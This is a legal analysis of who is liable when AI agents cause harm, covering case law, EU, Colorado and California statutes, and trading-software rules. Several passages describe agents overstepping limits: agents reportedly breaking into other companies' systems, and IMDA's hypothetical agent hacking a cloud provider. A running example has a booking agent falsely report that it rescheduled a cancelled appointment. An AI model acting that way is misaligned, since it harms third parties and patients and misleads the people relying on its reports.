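Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents that take actions. Most of the decisions lawyers cite concern chatbots, search summaries or screening software, and one of the most useful involves a trading program from 2017. In August 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law had no clear answer.

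In March 2026, an American federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request to browse and buy things for them. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the court acted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even though the customers had. By June the case was before a federal appeals court. The agent was doing what Perplexity had built it to do, so the ruling gives little guidance on what a company should know about its agent's mistakes.

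### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

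In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay CA$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced price. The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that someone reasonably relies on. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

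Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his, though people often attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

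The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other. The clinic group would get a similar answer if it argued that the heart patient should have checked the online diary. It would have a better argument if it had texted the patient a list of their appointments that showed no cardiology follow-up, because the patient would then have had the correct information without looking for it.

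Rivers found a lack of care mainly because the chatbot's answer was wrong and Air Canada had no good explanation. He didn't ask whether the airline knew its chatbot was giving wrong answers, or how it had tested the chatbot. In a February 2023 email, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The email came too late to matter in Moffatt's case, but if the chatbot had misled another passenger in March, it would have been strong evidence of actual knowledge.

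Missing evidence also hurt the airline's case. It gave no figures for the bereavement fare, so Rivers inferred that its figures wouldn't have helped it and used Moffatt's. IMDA's paper raises the concern that cost, delay and trade secrecy would often stop claimants from finding out what had happened inside an agent. Rivers's inference was only about the price of a ticket, but if a court drew the same kind of inference about missing logs, it would weaken the case of a deployer that had kept none.

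The decision has very little authority because it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the ruling as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The case may not be about AI, since the airline never explained how its chatbot worked. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

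### Google's search summaries

In January 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, linked two German publishing companies to scams. The summaries included claims that the main company lured customers into subscriptions and sent invoices after telephone calls that had never happened. The publishers said the software had mixed them up with unrelated businesses. They complained on 2 February, and Google referred them to an online form. A search eight days later still produced much the same text.

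LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled mostly in the publishers' favour on 28 May. It prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court based its decision on a company's right to protect its reputation.

Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information, so it had to act only after being told of an obvious violation. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives three reasons: the summaries used their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no remedy.

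Google also argued that users could check the summaries for themselves, but the court rejected this, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court also rejected the argument that people know AI-generated information "should not be blindly trusted", according to *AI and Liability* (2026) by the security expert Bruce Schneier. This makes it less likely that a clinic group could protect itself with a line at the bottom of the screen warning that its agent makes mistakes.

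The ruling made Google's knowledge much less important because it treated the summaries as Google's own content. If they had been other people's content, Google's responsibility would have depended on when it learned of an obvious violation. The court also didn't need to decide whether Google had been careless, because German law lets a court prohibit a future violation without finding anybody at fault. A publisher suing for damages would normally have to prove carelessness, and might cite tests from early 2026 that, according to Schneier, found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews.

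This was also an interim order from a lower court, and Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, presents the ruling as one of two recent German decisions in an emerging debate. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had a similar claim pending against Google in June 2026, over a summary that identified him as a sex offender.

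### A supplier that acts for employers

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for somebody else, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. In the American case *Mobley v Workday*, the court used this definition to decide whether a software supplier could be sued for its customers' hiring decisions.

Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and none of them hired him. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 a federal court in California let much of his case continue. It ruled that Workday could count as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it their usual job of rejecting applicants or choosing whom to consider. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age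 claim. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated against anyone.

Mobley's surviving claims in 2024 were for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever its purpose. They therefore didn't require proof that Workday knew of any discrimination. The court dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

According to PYMNTS, the case suggests that suppliers could be directly liable, in addition to the employers who use their tools. That wouldn't excuse the employers. The heart patient couldn't rely on the same theory, because it depends on discrimination statutes that treat an employer's agent as an employer. To hold the system provider liable for negligence, the patient would have to show that the provider was itself careless.

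### The trading program and its programmer

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt more directly with what people know when software acts without them. B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The program normally took its prices from the market, but its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when it lacked enough market data.

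In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with very few orders. Its software then automatically bought ether at the best available price for some customers who had borrowed to trade. That was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades weren't valid because its customers had made a mistake about the price. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can make a contract void if the other side knew about it. If the other side didn't know but ought to have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the program traded, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

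Four of the five judges examined what the programmer, Boonen, had known and intended. His program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so what it did reflected his intentions when he wrote it. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from such a mistake. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when data was missing, so Quoine lost on the contract claim.

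Lord Mance dissented. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and their circumstances, and concluded that such a trader would have realised immediately that something had gone badly wrong with the exchange. He thought B2C2 shouldn't have been able to keep the profits just because it had left the trading to a computer.

The majority's test works only if somebody decided in advance what the software would do, as Boonen did when he chose the number 10. Nobody decided that the clinic's agent should cancel a cardiology appointment without booking a replacement. The developer, the system provider and the clinic group could all truthfully say that they never had this action in mind, and the court would find no relevant knowledge. The test is still useful when a fault is discovered after purchase. The majority considered what the programmer knew up to the moment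 of each trade, and on the same approach a clinic group that discovered a fault in March couldn't rely on what it had believed when it bought the agent in January.

Lord Mance's test doesn't require anyone to have planned the action, so it seems a better fit for agents whose behaviour varies. But it works best when the mistake is obvious. Any trader would notice a price 250 times too high, whereas a message confirming that an appointment has moved looks normal. A court would have to decide what its imaginary observer could see. The clinic group would seem not to know about the mistake if the observer saw only the message, but if the observer also saw the diary, the group would seem to know about every mistake as soon as it happened, which is close to strict liability.

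Both tests also address a contract law issue, whether one trader could hold another to a mistaken bargain. Negligence depends on what the clinic group should have found out and done beforehand. *Quoine* comes from Singapore's highest court, so it carries much more authority than *Moffatt*, but mainly for deterministic programs that make contracts.

### An insurer accused of knowing its tool was unreliable

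The pending American litigation against the insurer UnitedHealth is closer to the heart patient's argument about knowledge. Since November 2023, patients and bereaved families have accused UnitedHealth of cutting off payment for care after a hospital stay by relying on nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need such care. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to override doctors even though it knew the tool was wrong about 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to what care a patient may need.

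The 90% figure comes from appeals. The claimants allege that more than 90% of the denials patients challenged were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients challenge a denial. If both figures are right, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win about 180. The appeals would not show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the tool's error rate across all denials could be far below 90%.

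The reversals would still be good evidence that UnitedHealth had reason to investigate. An insurer that loses nine appeals in ten can review a sample of the denials nobody appealed. Similarly, if ten patients complained that the clinic group's agent had cancelled their appointments and nine were right, the group would be careless not to check the diary for other such cancellations.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, so the case may never establish what the company knew. He let the claimants continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the accompanying duty of good faith. They say UnitedHealth promised in their insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. If UnitedHealth broke that promise by letting software decide, it could be liable even if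 the software was accurate. A clinic group that promises on its website that "our receptionists handle every request" faces the same risk.

### What the FTC chairman said, and what followed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects American consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke about AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), his position is that businesses using agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. He compared agents to other tools, saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also objected to describing agents as if they were human, because he thinks it helps companies avoid liability.

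The comparison is convincing when an agent follows its instructions. It is less helpful when the agent doesn't, for example when a clinic tells it to move an appointment and it only cancels it. The clinic group still chose the tool and its permissions, but whether it chose carelessly is a separate question.

Ferguson was giving his view of existing law at an event, so his remarks don't bind any court. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies need logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they gave and what limits they enforced. A cautious company might well treat the remarks as a standard, and such logs would help the clinic group anyway. But a patient couldn't win a negligence case merely by showing that a deployer had ignored the remarks.

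Ferguson's emphasis has changed in these remarks. Two years earlier, he opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that the possibility of misuse by others didn't prove Rytr had caused substantial harm. The FTC later cancelled its order against the company under his chairmanship. The two positions are compatible if he distinguishes between a tool that others might misuse and an agent that a company deploys itself.

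The FTC had already opened an investigation when he spoke. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the investigation had begun earlier in the year. METR evaluates the safety of AI models. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands gather evidence before a possible lawsuit and are not findings that either company broke the law.

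On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The claims, which are still unproven, concern what OpenAI told consumers, not a wrong action by an agent.

The FTC's other work that month was more traditional. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter, lists its main actions from 2 to 8 October, which concerned car prices, martial arts franchises, contact lenses and hospital charges. On hospital charges, Ferguson warned 24 large healthcare companies that incomplete price information could be deceptive. The FTC evidently pays attention to what healthcare companies tell patients, so a clinic whose agent regularly reported appointments that didn't exist could plausibly attract its interest. But the injured patient couldn't sue under the FTC Act, because only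 the FTC can enforce it.

Laws that require intent are a worse fit for agents' mistakes. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws aren't well equipped to deal with agents, as Zweifel-Keegan reports. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. That requirement was less of an obstacle in the Perplexity case, because the company had designed its agent to enter Amazon accounts. It would be a serious obstacle if a booking agent broke into another clinic's diary without anyone intending it to.

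### What the cases establish

| Proposition | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation is responsible for what its software tells people | *Moffatt* and the Munich ruling | One is a small claim, and the other is an interim order that Google intends to appeal |
| It can't escape by saying that people could have checked | *Moffatt* and the Munich ruling | Neither claimant had received the correct information directly |
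| A supplier can be liable for a job its customers hand over to it | *Mobley* | The court was applying discrimination law to unproven allegations |
| A programmer's knowledge counts when a fixed program makes a contract | *Quoine* | Nobody fixes an AI agent's actions in advance |

The first two propositions would help the heart patient most, because the agent falsely reported that it had moved the appointment. They would help less with a claim about the cancellation itself. If the agent had cancelled the appointment and told nobody, the patient would have no false statement to rely on and would have to show that the clinic group was careless in how it chose, tested or supervised the agent.

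None of these cases settles how much testing a deployer must do, or whether it is expected to know about a fault that researchers have published but its own staff have never seen. *Moffatt* came closest, but Rivers heard no evidence about testing. No court has yet decided whether a 99% success rate is a defence or an admission that the deployer expected one request in a hundred to go wrong.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents will harm other people. Suppose the clinic group had tested its agent thoroughly, kept urgent cancellations for its receptionists and checked the diary every night, and the agent had still cancelled the heart patient's appointment. The group would probably win a negligence case, and the patient would bear the loss.

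## Statutory duties to test, oversee and keep records

Courts haven't settled how much testing a deployer must do, but a legislature can specify in advance the precautions every deployer must take. The heart patient would then have to show only that the clinic group failed to take one of those precautions and that this caused the injury, not that a reasonable clinic group would have taken it.

### How breach and compliance count in a negligence claim

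In *Martin v Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy after dark and killed the man driving it. The buggy had no lights, though a New York statute required them. The trial judge let the jury decide whether this was careless, but the state's highest court ruled that breaking the statute without an excuse was negligence in itself, which counted against his widow's claim. American lawyers call this negligence per se. It doesn't prove causation, so the party relying on the breach still has to show that the missing lights contributed to the crash.

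Section 14 of the Restatement limits the rule to statutes meant to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens the law required, and the sea washed the animals overboard. The sheep's owner lost his claim for breach of the statute because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on the ship. Similarly, a clinic group that broke a law against discriminatory software wouldn't automatically be negligent towards a heart patient whose appointment disappeared for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

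The effect of breaching a statutory duty varies from place to place. Some American states treat a breach only as evidence of negligence. California presumes negligence unless the defendant shows that it acted as a reasonable person would have. In England a breach is usually only evidence of negligence, unless Parliament meant the statute to give victims their own right to sue.

Breaching a statute hurts a defendant's case more than complying with it helps. Under section 16 of the Restatement, a court can find a defendant negligent even if the defendant complied with the statute, because statutes normally set a minimum standard. For example, a clinic group that kept every log the law required could still be negligent if it never read them.

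### Which agents are high-risk in the EU

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. An agent isn't high-risk just because it acts autonomously.

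The clinic group's agent probably isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives scheduling medical appointments as an example of a use outside the category for emergency calls and triage, partly because it doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies. Software that decides which patients an emergency department treats first is inside the category. Losing an urgent cardiology follow-up like the heart patient's can still threaten someone's life.

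The example concerns only that category. Another category covers systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare, or to grant or withdraw those services. The Commission's examples include software that decides who gets priority for limited home-care hours. A booking agent that ranked a public health service's waiting list by need might therefore be high-risk, even if one that only moves appointments at patients' request is not.

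Three other points in the draft matter for agents:

- Adding human approval doesn't take a system out of a high-risk category, though it can help to show that the system does only narrow or preparatory work, which may qualify for an exemption.
- If several agents work together towards a high-risk purpose, they count as one system.
- If a provider markets an agent for almost any job without clearly excluding high-risk ones, the agent counts as high-risk.

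A deployer can also take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. If the clinic group started using its booking agent to sort emergency callers by urgency, it could become responsible for the design, testing and documentation that the Act normally requires of the provider. The European Commission says its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026).

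### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

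High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Replacing an agent's underlying model looks like a significant change, so a provider that does this every few months probably wouldn't keep the exemption for long. But the exemption gives providers a reason to delay updates, including ones that would make an agent safer.

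Some duties already apply to agents that aren't high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI. Deployers must also help their staff understand AI, but the amendment clarified that they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### What Article 26 requires of deployers

Suppose the system provider sells the clinic group a version of the agent that also ranks emergency callers by urgency. From December 2027 the group would have the duties in the European Commission's *Article 26*, unless the exemption for older systems applied. The main ones are:

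| Duty | What the clinic group would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Use the agent as the provider's instructions describe |
| Assign human oversight | Choose staff with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Control input data | Make sure that any data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Monitor | Watch how the agent operates, following the instructions |
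| Suspend | Stop using the agent if there is reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, and tell the supplier and the authorities |
| Report | Immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities, about any serious incident |
| Keep logs | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| Inform people | Tell patients that a high-risk system is making decisions about them or helping to make them |

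A deployer must suspend an agent once it has reason to think the agent dangerous, even if it isn't certain. If two receptionists noticed in March that the agent was losing urgent callers, the clinic group would have that reason and couldn't wait for the provider to find the cause. The trigger resembles constructive knowledge in negligence, but the statute also requires suspension. In an ordinary negligence case, the group could argue that closer monitoring was a reasonable response.

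Serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly cause death or serious harm to someone's health. A missed emergency call could therefore qualify even if the caller's illness was the immediate cause of the death or harm.

The Act requires organisations to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Patients can sue years after an injury, so a healthcare provider should probably keep its logs much longer than the minimum.

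The oversight duty depends on how the provider designed the system. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret their output and override or reverse it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this naively assumes both that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The objection is stronger for an agent that makes hundreds of payments a minute than for one whose actions staff can easily reverse.

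Breaking these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but none of that money goes to the patient. The Act doesn't create a claim for compensation, so national law determines how a breach affects a damages case. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have let courts presume a causal link in some claims where the defendant had broken such duties, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

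### What providers must tell deployers

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions covering its intended purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people. The instructions must also explain the oversight measures and how to collect and interpret the logs. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) links these disclosures to the risk of misuse and over-reliance, since deployers who don't know a system's limits may trust it too much.

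Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The Act sets no minimum percentage. A provider could declare 99% accuracy without revealing that most failures involve urgent callers, unless the duty to disclose known risks required it to. The clinic group should compare the declared accuracy with the disclosed risks and ask the provider about any gaps.

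These disclosures, like the specific warnings in system cards, would make it harder for a deployer to argue that a failure was unforeseeable. If the provider knew about a fault and did not disclose it, the clinic group has a much better defence and possibly a claim against the provider.

### Colorado drops its duty of care

Colorado passed one of the first broad American AI laws in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and would also have required annual impact assessments. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts, and then repealed it before it took effect.

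Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

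When a tool contributes to a decision against someone, Colorado's law gives the employer 30 days to explain the tool's role, CFO Dive reports. The law also applies to healthcare organisations, and developers and deployers can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

The heart patient would gain little from either version. The first was about discrimination, so even a clear breach might not have supported negligence per se for an appointment lost at random. The second depends on a consequential decision, and an agent that mishandles a rescheduling hasn't clearly made a decision about the patient's access to healthcare. Goodwin expects businesses to use AI governance standards to show that they took reasonable care, so whether they did may still matter even though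 the legislature removed the duty.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't require any tests or records. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a way to ensure accountability, citing cases in which chatbots coaxed children into self-harm.

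The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, leaves other defences in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A Californian clinic group could still argue that:

- the patient would have had the heart attack even if the follow-up had gone ahead;
- no reasonable clinic group would have anticipated this type of harm;
- the system provider was partly to blame for hiding a known fault.

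The clinic group couldn't argue that the agent, rather than the group, cancelled the appointment. That argument was already weak, because an agent isn't a legal person and the group chose to use it. Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

Cases will be difficult when a defendant argues that an agent's autonomy made the harm unforeseeable. Defendants can no longer avoid liability by saying that the agent decided by itself, but they may have a defence if nobody could have predicted what it would do. Courts could distinguish the two arguments by asking for evidence. A clinic group is making a real argument about foreseeability if it shows its test results, the provider's warnings and what researchers knew at the time. If it shows only that agents are unpredictable, it is probably repeating the barred defence.

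AB 316 doesn't impose strict liability either. The patient still has to prove that the clinic group failed to take ordinary care, as California law generally requires.

### What Knight Capital's software did in 45 minutes

Financial regulators have much longer experience of making companies test software that acts by itself. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital began using new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme. A technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers, where old code started running instead. The old code couldn't detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of erroneous orders to the market in about 45 minutes.

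Knight received automated emails about the error before trading opened, but its staff didn't act on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool had no link to the order system, so orders didn't stop automatically when they exceeded the company's limits. Knight lost $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2010 market access rule requires brokers to maintain documented controls reasonably designed to manage such risks. According to Mondaq, the controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above preset financial limits, among other risks. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and hadn't properly reviewed the ones it had. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule.

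The SEC had to prove only that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that Knight could have foreseen this particular failure or that a particular investor had lost money. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so those losses gave the company a far stronger reason to be careful. A clinic group has less of this incentive, because when its agent loses an appointment, most of the harm falls on the patient. The argument for compulsory precautions is therefore stronger for booking agents than for trading software.

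The EU's rules are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to have a clear method for testing trading algorithms before using or substantially updating them. They must keep testing separate from live trading, release algorithms within preset limits, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

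### What carries over to AI agents

| Trading rule | Equivalent for the booking agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release and before substantial updates | Rerun the dangerous cases when the model, instructions or tools change | Well, but one pass proves less because an agent's behaviour varies |
| Release within preset limits | Start with routine appointments at one clinic | Well |
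| Have someone review material changes beforehand | Make a named manager approve each change | Well, if the provider announces its updates |
| Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders | Be able to switch off the agent's access to the diary | Partly, because this doesn't restore appointments it has already cancelled |
| Test at twice the highest trading volume of the past six months | Test with twice as many calls as on the busiest day | Poorly, because the heart patient's agent could fail on a quiet day |

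Knight's failure was easy to detect once somebody looked, because the number of orders was absurdly high. A limit on volume would have stopped it. The clinic group could similarly suspend its agent after 50 cancellations without rebookings in an hour. That limit would catch an update that broke every booking, but not an agent that lost five appointments a month. The nightly comparison with the diary would find those five, so agents need checks on individual results as well as on volume.

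Trading algorithms also tend to have clearer rules. Software can check whether an order exceeds a price or size limit, but an agent may misinterpret a patient who says "push it back a week". And trading firms already have licences, compliance departments and a regulator familiar with their business. Many organisations that deploy agents have none of these, so complying with a law that copied the trading rules in full could cost a small practice more than the agent saves.

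### Whether fixed duties are better

The best argument for fixed duties is that people can follow them without predicting what a court will think. A clinic manager can act on "keep logs for at least six months" far more easily than on "take reasonable care". Records also help victims, because a patient can't prove that the agent falsely reported success if nobody kept its messages. But a duty to keep logs helps the patient only if a court will order the clinic group to hand them over.

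The main argument against these duties is that legislatures are slow and agents change quickly. The EU postponed its Annex III duties by 16 months, during which developers will probably replace their models several times. A fixed list of uses also leaves gaps, as the appointment example shows. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new Act, but only after someone has recognised the danger.

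Fixed duties can also reward paperwork. The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify its controls every year. Knight's certificate for 2012 described the company's processes for maintaining its controls, but didn't confirm that the controls met the rule. A law requiring 300 tests of every booking agent would invite the same response. A clinic group could pass by testing 300 simple requests to move eye appointments, and then use the certificate in its defence when the heart patient sued.

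These objections apply much less to duties to keep logs, report serious harm and be able to switch an agent off. Those duties will still make sense when the models have changed, and a company can't easily satisfy them with a policy document. The right number and type of tests depend on what the agent can do and whom it could hurt, so legislatures have good reason to leave testing requirements to an open standard. The market access rule partly does this already, because it names the risks that controls must address but requires only that the controls be "reasonably designed".

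## Liability that does not depend on the deployer's fault

A deployer can comply with every statute and take every reasonable precaution, and its agent can still injure somebody. Under negligence law, the victim then bears the loss because nobody was careless. Other rules, some already law and some only proposed, would make a company pay anyway. They differ in which company pays and what the victim has to prove.

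### When everyone was careful

IMDA's working group explored this problem through its hypothetical case about Alice, who had told her personal assistant agent to check with her before doing anything sensitive. While she slept, the agent broke into a cloud company's systems to get the details it needed to book her class. The cloud company lost money because of the disruption. Its other customers' personal data leaked, and some of them lost money to identity thieves.

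IMDA's paper considers what each party did or could have done. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and the system provider could have tested for both. The browser tool worked correctly, since it only carried out the clicks the agent chose. Alice repeated her safeguard with every new task, and the group questioned how far a non-technical user should have to watch an agent that might do something unexpected at any moment. The cloud company's security met the industry standard. The group accepted that the break-in could have happened even if all of them had taken reasonable care.

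Even a careless party might not be liable to the cloud company. Singapore law imposes a duty of care only when the claimant and defendant have a close enough relationship, and some members doubted that the system provider had such a relationship with a company it had never dealt with. If it did, it would owe a duty of care to everyone.

The heart patient doesn't have that second difficulty, because clinics owe their patients a duty of care. But the patient would still lose a negligence claim against a clinic group that had been careful.

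### Treating the agent as an employee

If a receptionist carelessly cancelled the heart patient's follow-up, the clinic group would have to pay, however well it had trained and supervised her. This is vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong. The usual justification is that a business that profits from its employees' work should also pay for the harm that work causes, and can insure against that harm more easily than a victim can.

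The same reasoning seems to apply when an AI agent does the receptionist's job. Without vicarious liability for AI agents, the clinic group could reduce what it owes injured patients by replacing its receptionists with software.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce nevertheless rejects the idea. As Mishcon de Reya explain, a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI isn't a legal person. The clinic group could still be vicariously liable for an employee who misused the agent, such as a manager who carelessly switched off its approval requests.

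Parliament could remove that obstacle by passing a law, but a harder one would remain. An employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would need a standard for judging the agent's conduct. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of difficulty a "baseline problem" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*).

Suppose receptionists lose one appointment in 2,000 and the agent loses one in 4,000, but the agent makes some mistakes that no competent receptionist would. If the court compares each mistake with what a competent receptionist would have done, the agent will often count as careless even though it makes patients safer overall. If the court compares average error rates, the agent will never count as careless, and the heart patient will get no compensation.

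### Duties that a hospital can't hand over

English law has another route to liability, which doesn't require the agent to be a person. Some organisations owe a non-delegable duty, so they can give the work to somebody else but remain responsible if that person does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent, even if it had chosen the contractor carefully. The girl had been in the school's care and had no say in who taught her. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed a similar duty to a patient treated by self-employed dentists.

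The taskforce added these duties to the final version of its statement, giving as examples an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. It thinks an organisation is likely to be liable if AI causes harm that the organisation had such a duty to prevent, even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI. If the clinic group was careful, this may be the heart patient's best chance of compensation from it.

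The clinic group could argue that its non-delegable duty covers treatment but not booking appointments. That argument would be weak if the agent had chosen a drug dose. It is stronger for bookings, though the patient could respond that a cardiology follow-up is part of the treatment and that cancelling it is much like withholding treatment.

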